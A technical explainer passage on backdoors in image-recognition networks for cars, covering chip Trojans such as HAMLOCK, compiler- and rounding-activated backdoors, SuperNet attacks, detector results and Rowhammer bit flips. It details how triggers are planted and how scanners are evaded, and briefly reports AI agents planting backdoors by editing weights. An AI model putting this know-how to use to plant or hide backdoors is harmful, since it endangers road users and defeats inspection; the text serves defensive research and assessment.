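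The argument is weaker on access to the car. Someone who can break into a car at night has simpler ways of causing a crash, and someone who controls its updates could probably install worse software directly. The Trojan's advantage is that it leaves no altered file for an investigator to find. That would matter most to an attacker who wanted to keep a dormant Trojan in thousands of cars. This attacker would need to load the backdoor remotely, through the hidden interface, which nobody has built.

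A company that supplies both the chip and its software updates has both kinds of access without breaking in. Xilinx was in this position with the DPU and its toolchain after it bought DeePhi in 2018. Li and colleagues gave DeePhi as their example of a combined supplier. Nothing suggests that Xilinx ever misused the position. But vehicle cybersecurity rules require assessors to rate how feasible the attack is, and the number of supply-chain links that one supplier controls is probably a better guide to that than the skill the attack demands.

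Model updates make the attack harder because the replacement weights are made for a particular network. In the 2023 version, Warnecke and colleagues called reloading them cumbersome and noted that the attacker would need the new model each time. For the final version, they retrained three networks on 4,400 more pictures and inserted the backdoor after each of 20 rounds. It still worked in 79% to 92% of cases on average, depending on the network and the method. A small update may therefore leave the backdoor working if the Trojan can still recognise the model. An update that switches to a different network would presumably disable it until somebody loaded new weights.

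### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Newer attacks show that some Trojans need only one kind of access. The attack on FINN by Ahmed and colleagues needs neither the trained model nor later access to the device, because it works on the final class scores whatever the weights are. Warnecke and colleagues wrote that planting a backdoor through the accelerator always requires exploiting at least two weaknesses, because the model is usually unknown when the Trojan is inserted. That does not hold for toolchains, such as FINN, that build a new circuit for each network.

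The drawbacks are a cruder effect and a larger circuit. The version that permanently swaps two classes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 15 percentage points, which any customer who tested the network after activation would notice. Across the versions, the number of lookup tables (the FPGA's basic logic units) grew by up to 2.50% for that network and 6.71% for a smaller one.

*Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, a 2026 conference paper, presents six Trojans that also need no second visit from the attacker. They tamper with the weights inside an FPGA accelerator and gradually lower its accuracy, to as little as 15.2%, while adding about 0.30% more logic. The attacker doesn't have to put a patch on anything but can't choose which sign the car misreads. By contrast, an attack by Bhuekar (2025) gives the attacker a form of control after deployment. Ahmed and colleagues describe it as using hidden instructions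 to make an accelerator change individual bits of the weights.

The skill needed to design a Trojan may also be falling. According to *CITADEL* (2026), building realistic examples by hand is slow and must start afresh for each circuit. *CITADEL* uses language models to generate them, to give researchers more examples for testing their detectors. Similar tools would also help an attacker design a Trojan, though they would not provide access to a foundry or a car.

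The natural test for an altered chip is to run the same model on trusted hardware and compare the answers. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) complicates this test by showing that an altered model can give different answers on unaltered chips. Different graphics processors add up the same numbers in different orders and round as they go, so their results differ in the last few digits. Möller and colleagues adjusted a network until its two highest scores for a chosen picture were almost tied, so that these tiny differences decided the answer. Excluding two set-ups that calculated identically on one network, the success rate averaged 94% or more, and the altered networks typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

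If a car's accelerator chip and a trusted computer classify a picture differently, the fault may therefore lie in the model rather than the chip. A signature on the weights wouldn't show which is at fault, because a dishonest provider would have signed the altered weights. Further training might, because a single training step cut the success rate of Möller and colleagues' backdoor to 6% or less, whereas the chip-based backdoor in Warnecke and colleagues' simulation survived 20 rounds of training.

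Researchers also disagree about the value of monitoring the network while it runs. Warnecke and colleagues accept that monitoring activations might reveal their backdoor, but they think the extra work would defeat the purpose of having an accelerator. One of the researchers behind HAMLOCK, an attack that divides a backdoor between the model and the chip, told Help Net Security that tracking a model's internal behaviour during operation can be very effective. He would combine it with an inspection of the finished silicon. Warnecke and colleagues consider such an inspection impractical because it requires specialised microscopes and a great deal of expert work, and has to be repeated for every chip.

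## HAMLOCK: a backdoor divided between model and chip

Li and colleagues hid the wrong answers in the weights and used the chip to activate them. Warnecke and colleagues changed only the chip, not the weights file. In each attack, either the weights or the chip contains everything that makes the answer wrong, so an inspector with full access to that part could in principle find it.

Amgain and colleagues at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida designed HAMLOCK, an attack that divides a backdoor between a model and a chip so that neither contains all of it. They released it in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. On its own, the altered model classifies a picture correctly even when the picture contains the trigger, and the altered chip interferes only when it runs the altered model.

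### How the two halves work together

The attacker changes the weights of one to three neurons so that they respond much more strongly to a small pattern than to anything in an ordinary picture. The rest of the network barely depends on these neurons, so the network's answer stays the same. On the chip, a small circuit compares the neurons' activations with a threshold. If all of them exceed it, another circuit adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen class, which makes that class the output.

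Suppose a stop sign has the pattern in one corner, and the network scores it 9 for "stop" and 4 for "right of way". The altered neuron's activation is 6 when the pattern is present, the chip's threshold is 3, and the chip adds 10.

| Model | Chip | Neuron's activation | Score for "stop" | Score for "right of way" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0.4 | 9 | 4 | Stop |
| Altered | Ordinary | 6 | 9 | 4 | Stop |
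| Original | Altered | 0.4 | 9 | 4 | Stop |
| Altered | Altered | 6 | 9 | 14 | Right of way |

A laboratory that runs the altered model on its own computers gets the result in the second row, and one that tests the altered chip with a trusted model gets the result in the third. Both would pass the part they were testing, even if they knew what the trigger looked like.

Amgain and colleagues also tested whether the attack could use a conventional backdoor, planted in the model by mislabelling some of the training pictures. They found no single neuron that clearly separated pictures with the trigger from those without it. The chip would therefore have had to monitor many neurons at once, which takes more circuitry and is easier to detect.

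The simplest version of HAMLOCK alters one neuron in the first layer, which receives the pixels directly. An inspector might examine the first-layer neurons one by one, so another version alters three neurons in three randomly chosen layers. The attacker needs sample pictures to tune this version. On one CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time with 100 pictures and 70% with five. A chip vendor would normally have a few of the customer's pictures for checking performance.

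### A downloaded model, or the customer's own

Amgain and colleagues describe two ways the model and chip parts of the backdoor could come together. In one, the victim downloads a trained model from a public repository such as Hugging Face and sends it to a manufacturer to put on a chip. The attacker has already altered the model, and the repository's scan found nothing. This attack depends heavily on chance, because the victim must pick both the altered model and the dishonest manufacturer. A manufacturer that recommends particular models for its own chips would have better odds.

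In the other scenario, the victim trains a model and hands it to the manufacturer, which alters the weights and adds the circuits, so the attack needs only one dishonest company. Nobody scans the model afterwards, because the victim trusts it and has no practical way to read the weights back out of the finished device.

Model scanners are therefore an obstacle only when the victim downloads the model. A manufacturer that receives the customer's own model could plant an ordinary backdoor in the weights without altering the circuits. The customer could then test the model only by giving it images and checking its outputs, and in Amgain and colleagues' experiments an ordinary backdoor passed such tests about as well as HAMLOCK did. Altering the chip would still help the attacker if an investigator later extracted the weights, or if the backdoor had to stay inactive until a certain date. But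 dividing the backdoor is most useful when someone competent inspects the model before it reaches the chip.

The attack may also depend on the compiler. On a chip built for a single network, the Trojan is permanently located in the circuits that compute the altered neurons. A general-purpose accelerator has no fixed place for any neuron, so the compiler has to assign the altered ones to the arithmetic units that contain the Trojan. Amgain and colleagues consider this easy because the same vendor supplies the compiler and the chip.

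### Results on digits, signs and photographs

The experiments used four public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet (photographs of 1,000 kinds of object). The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel square in a corner of the picture. The range of accuracy losses below covers two one-neuron versions and the three-neuron version.

| Dataset and network | Loss of clean accuracy, percentage points | Success rate, model alone | Success rate on altered chip, one neuron | Success rate on altered chip, three neurons |
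|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.0% | 100% | 96.8% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2% | 100% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.5% | 100% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 2.3 to 2.8 | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.8 to 2.6 | 0.1% | 100% | 97.0% |

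HAMLOCK's success rates are higher than those of Hu-Fu's stranger test or Warnecke and colleagues' stop signs, and its trigger is far smaller. Its main weakness is the loss of accuracy on ImageNet, which fell from 71.6% to 68.8% in the worst case. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 pictures, so sampling error is only about 0.2 points. A customer who had trained the model would notice the drop, but might well blame it on rounding.

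The attack would be harder in a car than in these tests. The researchers pasted the square onto digital pictures, so its colours were always exactly right. The square is nine pixels, about 0.02% of an ImageNet picture, and a camera on a moving car would rarely reproduce them exactly. The networks also used 32-bit decimal numbers, and rounding these for a small accelerator could weaken the attack, as it did with Warnecke and colleagues' attack.

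It is also unclear how often the Trojan would fire by mistake. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was the same with and without the altered chip, so false activations must be rare. But most of the figures have only one decimal place, so rounding could hide false activations on 0.04% of pictures. At 30 frames a second, that would be a wrong answer roughly every 80 seconds. An attacker who wanted the Trojan to stay dormant on the road would have to test it on many more pictures.

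An attacker can prevent accidental activation by requiring more than one trigger. When Amgain and colleagues set the chip to require squares in both bottom corners, the attack succeeded on every picture with both squares and on none with only one. They also describe Trojans that activate after patterns appear in a certain order or after a car has driven a certain distance, but they give no results for these.

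### What the model scanners look for

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme for several years on methods for finding backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), identifies two main strategies. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find a pattern that sets off the backdoor. It needs a lot of computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has similar clean models for comparison.

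Amgain and colleagues tried six detectors on HAMLOCK, including Neural Cleanse, a well-known example of trigger inversion. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, takes each class in turn and computes the smallest patch that would make the network assign pictures of every other class to that class. For a network that recognises 43 traffic signs, this gives 43 patches. If 42 of them cover much of the picture and one covers nine pixels, the class with the tiny patch probably has a backdoor. In HAMLOCK, the attacker's nine pixels don't change the model's answer, so no class stands out.

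To build MNTD, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained many small models, some clean and some with backdoors, and then trained a detector to tell them apart from their outputs on about ten specially chosen inputs. They designed it for inspectors who can't see a model's weights, although Amgain and colleagues write that it looks for anomalies in the weights. It probably misses HAMLOCK because the altered model gives nearly the same answers as a clean one. MNTD needs only inputs and outputs, so someone could also run it on the model and chip together, but Amgain and colleagues ran it only on the model.

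Both methods had a detection rate of 0%. They also missed every model with DFBA, the undivided backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison, so the result is not strong evidence that dividing the backdoor helps it evade detection. DFBA comes from *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) and is entirely in the model's weights. It changes one neuron in each layer, and each changed neuron passes a stronger signal to the next until the last layer outputs the attacker's class.

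None of the six detectors uses weight analysis, although an altered HAMLOCK model differs from a clean one in its weights. In the one-neuron version, for example, a first-layer neuron responds only to one small pattern. An inspector who had the original file could find the change at once by comparing the two, but without the original it would be harder. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large networks, where a few odd weights no longer stand out. They also found that clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger, so an odd response inside a network does not prove an attack.

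### Detectors that examine each picture

The other four detectors check individual pictures for a trigger while the model is in use. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed IBD-PSC as a "firewall" for models from third parties. It multiplies some of the network's weights by a factor such as 1.5 and runs the picture again. As it changes more layers, the network becomes less confident in its original answer for an ordinary picture, but usually stays just as confident for a picture with a trigger.

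TED measures at each layer how close a picture's activations are to those of the class that the network finally chooses (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *TED-LaST*). With an ordinary backdoor, a patched stop sign starts out close to other stop signs and ends up among the right-of-way signs. In the HAMLOCK model, it stays among the stop signs through every layer.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) needs no access to the inside of the network. It blends the incoming picture with a series of other pictures and checks whether the answer changes. In the paper's example, a handwritten 8 blended with other digits gets various answers, but an 8 with the trigger is classified as a 7 every time. BBCaL is a newer detector that also uses only inputs and outputs.

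The usual measure for such detectors is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen triggered picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | What Amgain and colleagues tested | AUC for HAMLOCK | AUC for DFBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | Model alone | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
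| TED | Model alone | 0.47 to 0.51 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| STRIP | Model on the altered chip | 0.45 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| BBCaL | Model on the altered chip | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

(DFBA needs no altered chip, so its figures are all for the model alone.)

Only IBD-PSC and TED show a difference between the two attacks, and it is very large. In one case, IBD-PSC flagged 26.6% of HAMLOCK's triggered pictures, more than twice the maximum the paper gives in its text, but it also flagged 27.5% of the clean ones.

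This result is mostly expected from the design of the test. Without the altered chip, the network correctly classifies a stop sign with a small square patch on it, so a detector has no wrong answer to find. The result does show that a repository can't catch the attack by running these tools, but it is little evidence of whether they would work in the car. TED might do better there, because the chip changes only the final scores. The activations in every layer would indicate a stop sign, while the output would be "right of way". To use that mismatch, the defender would need trustworthy activations from a chip that may have been tampered with.

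Mo and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors can also evade TED if the attacker combines several tricks when preparing the training data, and they developed TED-LaST in response.

The results for STRIP and BBCaL are more informative because the chip was in place and the patched pictures did get wrong answers. STRIP looks for a trigger that forces the same answer whatever else is in the picture, so it should have had a good chance. It probably failed because blending changes the nine pixels too. The altered neurons then respond less strongly, the chip does nothing, and the answers vary as they would for a clean picture. DFBA also depends on a close match with the trigger, and STRIP did little better against it. A variant of STRIP that replaced parts of the picture, rather than blending over all of it, might do better because it would leave the trigger intact in many of the copies.

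BBCaL's best result was an AUC of 0.60, on traffic signs with the three-neuron version. In one test on ImageNet, it flagged 79% of the triggered images but also 77% of the clean ones, which is too many for use in a car.

*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) argues more generally that detectors of this kind depend on the backdoor being active when somebody inspects the model. It describes a backdoor that is dormant at inspection and that the owner can later revive unknowingly by training the model on new data. That attack needs no altered chip, but all of its misbehaviour is in the weights, whereas the HAMLOCK model has no wrong answer to revive.

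### Retraining and pruning

A customer who can't find a backdoor might still try to remove it. Fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further, may weaken the backdoor, and pruning can remove neurons that exist only for it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem even for ordinary backdoors.

The one-neuron versions of HAMLOCK still succeeded 100% of the time after every treatment. According to the paper's text, this held in all settings, but in its table the three-neuron version's success rate fell to between 89.5% and 96.8% on everything except MNIST. In one test, the defender was given pictures with the attacker's own trigger and the correct labels. This would normally be a great advantage, but the network already classified those pictures correctly, so the extra training had no mistake to correct. A small update to a car's model would therefore probably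 leave the attack working.

Pruning took more effort to defeat. In the basic attack, the altered neuron in the first layer is inactive on ordinary pictures, and pruning tools are designed to find such neurons. Amgain and colleagues therefore adjusted the neuron so that it also responds to ordinary pictures, though less strongly than to the trigger. They describe the change as slight, but it doesn't fit the abstract's statement that HAMLOCK gets past defences "without any adaptive optimization".

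### The claim that the Trojan is undetectable

The abstract also calls the hardware Trojan "undetectable", and Amgain and colleagues kept the word in the version they presented in 2026. They ran no hardware detection method, but predicted, with plausible arguments, that two methods would fail. They argued that feeding the chip large numbers of inputs in the hope of setting off the Trojan would not work because a neural network has too many internal states. They also argued that measuring side effects such as extra power consumption often needs special sensors, and that normal differences between chips would hide a Trojan so small.

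The evidence that the Trojan is small comes from synthesis, in which software turns a circuit description into logic gates and estimates their area and power. The estimates are for a 45-nanometre process, which is much coarser than those used for today's car computers. The three-neuron Trojan uses an estimated 0.024 milliwatts or so in any accelerator, so its share of the chip's power depends almost entirely on how much the rest of the chip uses.

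| Accelerator design | Power without Trojan | Added by one-neuron Trojan | Added by three-neuron Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ResNet-18 | 186.7 mW | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| For LeNet | 51.6 mW | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| For VGG-16 | 0.70 mW | 1.14% | 3.39% |

The added area never exceeded 0.10%. The abstract cites overheads "as low as 0.01%", which is accurate for the larger designs. But the attack targets small devices with tight power limits, and the design most like them is the VGG-16 one, which reuses the same few circuits to save space. Whether a tester could detect an extra 3.4% depends on how much clean chips vary, which Amgain and colleagues neither measured nor simulated. They write that all their overheads are far below the usual detection thresholds but don't say what those thresholds are.

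The HAMLOCK paper also does not test a reference execution as a defence. Its results suggest that this would work on pictures with the trigger, since the model alone almost always got those right and the altered chip got at least 93% of them wrong. On ordinary pictures, the model alone and the altered chip would agree.

DFBA is a reason for caution about such claims. Cao and colleagues called it "provably undetectable" by several leading defences, including Neural Cleanse and MNTD. Those two did miss it in the later tests, but IBD-PSC and TED, which Cao and colleagues had not tried, caught it nearly every time. The claims about HAMLOCK's hardware half have been neither proved nor tested.

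Swarup Bhunia, a HAMLOCK researcher, told Help Net Security that the attack can be hard to detect before deployment, a weaker claim than the one in the abstract. He recommends inspecting the silicon and monitoring the model in operation. He also expects the attack's method of tracking a few activations to work on language models running on similar chips, and his group is developing such attacks.

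## Backdoors that appear when a model is compiled or reconfigured

HAMLOCK needs an altered chip, but a model can also pass inspection and then misbehave on an unaltered one. The inspected model is rarely the exact program that the car runs. An engineer rounds its weights and compiles it before the car runs it, and the car may use only part of the network at a time. An attacker who anticipates these steps can plant a backdoor that stays dormant until one of them happens.

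### A network that changes size

A SuperNet is a large network containing many smaller ones, called subnetworks, that share its weights. The software picks a subnetwork while the device is running, depending on how much time and power are available. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that slows down in a storm, which gives it time to run a large, accurate subnetwork, and switches to a small, fast one when the weather clears. One SuperNet can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks. Training a SuperNet often takes more than a thousand hours on graphics processors, so organisations share trained ones, and an attacker can tamper with one before passing it on.

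An ordinary backdoor in a SuperNet is easy to find because the subnetworks share weights. When Oygenblik and colleagues planted one in a traffic-sign SuperNet in the usual way, nearly every subnetwork learned it, so an inspector could have found it by testing almost any of them. Even when they trained only one subnetwork on the altered pictures, the backdoor spread to many others.

VillainNet prevents most of this spread. It trains the target subnetwork to give the wrong answer for pictures with the trigger, and the other subnetworks to give the right answer for the same pictures. Training puts more weight on the right answer for subnetworks that resemble the target less. If the attacker measures resemblance by how much computation a subnetwork needs, the backdoor affects subnetworks that need about as much as the target. That would suit an attacker who wants the car to fail in storms but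 can't predict exactly which subnetwork it will use.

The researchers attacked six subnetworks in each of two SuperNets, on both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The backdoor's success rate in the targeted subnetwork ranged from 75.0% to 99.9% and reached 99% in half of the 24 tests, so the 99% in Georgia Tech's news statement does not hold in general. The two lowest rates were both for traffic signs. Other subnetworks mostly responded to the trigger no more often than chance, but in one CIFAR-10 test the backdoor also worked 72.3% of the time in the largest subnetwork.

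All of these tests used still pictures with a coloured square, and none involved a car or real weather. The attacker would also have to work out how the car's software chooses subnetworks. Oygenblik and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to do this by reverse engineering, but list the need to do so as a limitation.

### What the 66-fold cost measures

Oygenblik and colleagues estimated how many subnetworks an inspector would have to test to find one that responds unusually often to the trigger. They sampled 1,000 subnetworks at random from each of 12 attacked SuperNets and counted how many did. If four in 1,000 do, for example, an inspector will need 250 tests on average. Across the 12 SuperNets, this average ranged from 15 to 250, with a mean of 66 and a median of about 30.

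The 66-fold increase is in the average effort needed to find a backdoor that is present, although Georgia Tech describes it as the effort needed to verify that a system is safe. If four subnetworks in 1,000 respond, an inspector must test about 750 to have a 95% chance of finding one, and finding none would not show that the untested ones are safe.

The estimate also assumes that the inspector has the attacker's trigger. In the hardest case, none of the 1,000 sampled subnetworks gave the attacker's answer on more than 11.1% of the triggered pictures, compared with about 3% for a clean network. An inspector who had to guess the trigger would probably miss such a small difference.

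However, a manufacturer knows how its own software chooses subnetworks, so it could limit the car to a short list and test each one instead of sampling at random. Testing a list of eight would take eight times as much work as testing a fixed network, and a backdoor in any other subnetwork could never activate. Oygenblik and colleagues tried no defences, so this one is untested.

### How a compiler can change an answer

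Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. A neuron then subtracts 100 from the total.

| Order of addition | First step | Second step | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100.4, rounded to 100 | 0 |
| 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) | 0.8 | 100.8, rounded to 101 | 1 |

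If the next layer multiplies this activation by 50, the second order adds 50 to a class score and the first adds nothing.

Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller. Möller and colleagues ran a calculation that amounts to adding 0.0001 ten thousand times. The exact answer is 1, but one NVIDIA processor returned 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905.

Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster. For example, a compiler might combine "multiply by 0.1, add 0.3, then subtract 0.1" into "multiply by 0.1, then add 0.2". The algebra is the same but the rounding may not be. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, investigated whether an attacker could exploit this with official, unmodified compilers. They distinguish three degrees of agreement between an original model M and its compiled version C:

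- Semantic equivalence means that M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x, so all the class scores match.
- Decision equivalence means that the highest-scoring class is the same for every possible input.
- Observable decision equivalence means that the highest-scoring class is the same for every input in a finite test set.

The researchers first compiled three ordinary image networks with PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, for an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor. Compilation changed the scores slightly every time but never changed the answers for the 100 test pictures. The compilers therefore achieved only the third kind of agreement.

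The attack exploits the difference between the second and third kinds. The trigger brings certain neurons close to a threshold, and the tiny change in arithmetic caused by compilation pushes them past it. Later layers amplify the effect until the model predicts the attacker's class. In the uncompiled model, the same neurons stay below the threshold, so the trigger has no effect.

Chen, Peng and colleagues tested this attack on six image networks with all three compilers and both processors, 36 combinations in all. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's class about as often as chance. After compilation, it succeeded between 96.64% and 100% of the time (the abstract gives 100%). On ordinary pictures, the compiled and uncompiled models agreed at least 99.91% of the time, or all but nine times in 10,000 at worst. Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, gave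 the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models. The attack also worked with two more compilers, NVIDIA's TensorRT and one based on MLIR, though only on one small network.

The attacker can also target a single combination of compiler and processor. In one model, the backdoor succeeded 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the graphics processor and 10.8% of the time, roughly chance, on the other five combinations. A laboratory that compiled this model for its own desktop processor would find no fault.

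Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, none of which was known to have been tampered with. They adjusted pictures until a model's two highest scores almost tied, then checked whether compilation changed the answer. In 31 models they found a pattern that changed the answer at least 80% of the time, even with random values in the rest of the picture. But the patterns were large and would be difficult to put on a road sign. The finding is better evidence that compilation can change an answer when the top two scores are nearly tied than that popular models contain usable backdoors.

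### Backdoors activated by rounding

Rounding a network's weights can also activate a backdoor. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), Hong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks whose trigger worked 9% to 29% of the time at full precision and 96% to 100% of the time after the weights were rounded to 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Ma, Qiu and colleagues did something similar with the default settings of TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, two common tools for preparing models for phones. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated Hong and colleagues' attack and got a success rate above 90% at 8 bits.

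In these attacks, a dishonest model provider has to predict how the customer will round the weights, because a different rounding method can disable the backdoor. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QuRA, an attack that avoids this problem. QuRA starts from a clean model and tampers with the tool that rounds its weights.

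Each weight lies between two permitted values, and the tool can round it up or down. If a neuron adds four weights of 0.34 and the nearest permitted values are 0.3 and 0.4, ordinary rounding gives a total of 1.2. Rounding all four up gives 1.6, a third higher, although no weight moves by more than one step. QuRA chooses directions that strengthen the response to a trigger and uses other weights to keep the answers to ordinary inputs correct. It needs only the 512 or 1,024 unlabelled pictures that a customer supplies to calibrate the tool.

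The ranges below cover CIFAR-10 and two similar collections with 100 and 200 classes. The accuracy losses are relative to honest rounding.

| Network | Success rate, 4 bits | Largest accuracy loss, 4 bits | Success rate, 8 bits | Largest accuracy loss, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.5% to 96.2% | 1.9 points | 35.1% to 95.3% | 32.9 points |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% to 100% | 0.9 points | 61.3% to 98.5% | 9.6 points |
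| Vision transformer | Almost 100% | None | 98.1% to 99.9% | 0.5 points |

At 8 bits the steps are about 16 times finer than at 4 bits, so the direction of rounding matters less. On the two older designs, the attack either worked less reliably or, in several cases, reduced accuracy so much that a customer would notice. The finer steps did not protect the vision transformer, a newer kind of image network.

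Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits doesn't reliably remove existing backdoors. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents planted backdoors by editing the weights of models that process images and text. One backdoor in a content-moderation model still worked every time after rounding to 4 or 8 bits. In the other content-moderation models, rounding removed the backdoor but also made the model useless on ordinary inputs.

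### Defences and their costs

The defences researchers have tried mostly weaken these attacks without ruling them out. The table includes the backdoor by Möller and colleagues that depends on which graphics processor runs the model, even though none of the processors has been tampered with.

| Attack | Defence | Result | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler backdoor | Fine-tuning before compilation | Success fell from about 100% to between 4.8% and 24.4% | Needs labelled pictures and computing time |
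| Processor-dependent backdoor | Adding noise to every picture | Success fell sharply, but only with enough noise | May reduce accuracy |
| Processor-dependent backdoor | Changing how many pictures the processor handles at once | Success anywhere from about 0% to 100% | Unpredictable |
| Processor-dependent backdoor | Calculating partly at lower precision | Success fell to between about 10% and 25% | Leaves some backdoors working |
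| QuRA | Neural Cleanse | Flagged seven of nine models, then none after the attacker adapted | Needs internal data that rounded models rarely provide |

Fine-tuning looks the most useful, since it also works well against the processor-dependent backdoor. But it produces a new model, so the manufacturer must repeat the accuracy and safety tests. Fine-tuning also left the naturally occurring compiler triggers in place. Chen, Peng and colleagues also considered formal verification, which would prove mathematically that a compiler preserves a model's behaviour. Existing tools cover only some of a compiler's operations and check for logical errors, whereas these rounding differences arise in a compiler working correctly.

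Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against QuRA by keeping the original weights and comparing them with the rounded ones, although they did not test this. Ordinary rounding moves a weight within the permitted range by at most half a step, so larger moves would stand out. But some legitimate tools also round weights to a value other than the nearest because it improves accuracy, so a customer would need to know the tool's method to tell an attack from legitimate rounding. It may be simpler to round the original weights again with an independent tool and use that version.

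### Testing the version that the car will run

Testing the original model provides little evidence about any of these backdoors, so the manufacturer has to test the final compiled version in every configuration the car can use. A configuration includes the subnetwork, the weight precision, the compiler and its settings, the exact chip model, and the batch size, which is the number of images the chip processes at once. Batch size matters because it can change the order of the arithmetic. A car with eight subnetworks, two chip versions and two batch sizes has 32 configurations, and the manufacturer has to test them all again after a compiler update.

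Testing that skips even one configuration can miss the backdoor. Möller and colleagues also built backdoors meant to work on exactly one of up to five graphics processor configurations and stay dormant on the others. Their attempts succeeded 64% to 99% of the time, depending on the network and the processor.

The final version is the hardest to inspect because compilation usually removes functions that detectors such as Neural Cleanse need. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tried five detectors on networks with an ordinary backdoor. The detection rate was 20% at full precision and 0% at 8 bits, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. With five detectors and two datasets, 20% probably means two detections out of ten, so the drop is weak evidence. The low detection rate at full precision is at least as worrying as the drop.

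Testing the compiled model on ordinary pictures isn't enough either, because the compiler backdoor almost never changes the model's answers on them. The manufacturer needs to inspect the original model with tools that examine its internals, then test the compiled version on both ordinary and altered pictures. It can reduce this work by allowing fewer configurations. It can also reduce the risk of a tampered tool by doing the rounding and compiling itself, with software from a verified source. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, includes requirements for such development tools.

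## Memory bit flips caused by software: GPUHammer to GPUThor

Every attack described so far needs a dishonest supplier who alters the model, the toolchain or the chip before the customer gets it. Rowhammer works on untampered hardware because it exploits a physical weakness in memory chips. When a program repeatedly reads its own part of memory, bits can change in places where it has no permission to write. If those places hold a network's weights, the device runs a different network from the one its manufacturer tested. The model file in storage does not change, so its signature still verifies.

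### How reading one row disturbs the next

The main memory of computers, phones and graphics cards is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells form rows, and one wire controls each row. To read a single bit, the chip has to open the whole row and close it afterwards. The charge slowly leaks, so the chip restores, or refreshes, every row many times a second.

Opening and closing a row disturbs the cells next to it. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) describes two mechanisms. In the first, defects near the row's wire capture electrons while the row is open and release them when it closes. Some electrons drift into a neighbouring cell and lower its voltage, which can turn a 1 into a 0. In the second, the open row's electric field pulls electrons out of the neighbouring cell. Not all of them return, so the cell's voltage rises and a 0 can become a 1. Because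 of the way manufacturers pack the cells, each row affects half of its neighbour's cells in the first way and half in the second.

Opening a row once moves too little charge to flip a bit, so an attacker must open it thousands of times before the next refresh. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory tests in which the number of openings needed fell from 139,000 for an older type of computer memory (DDR3) to 10,000 for its successor (DDR4). It was 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type used in phones.

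Manufacturers have added a circuit that looks for rows that open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overwhelm it by opening many other rows as decoys.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many networks store each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent e, and ten give a fraction m. Apart from a few special cases, the weight is ±2^(e−15) × (1 + m/1024). The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits, as this example for a weight of 0.5 shows.

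| Bit that flips | e | m | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 14 | 1 | 0.5005 |
| Fraction bit worth 64 | 14 | 64 | 0.5313 |
| Sign bit | 14 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 30 | 0 | 32,768 |

With an input of 0.8, this weight normally adds 0.4 to a neuron's total. After the last flip in the table, it adds about 26,214, and the neuron's other inputs barely affect the total. Most trained weights lie between −2 and 2, and every weight in that range has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, so an attacker who can flip that bit to 1 has many possible targets.

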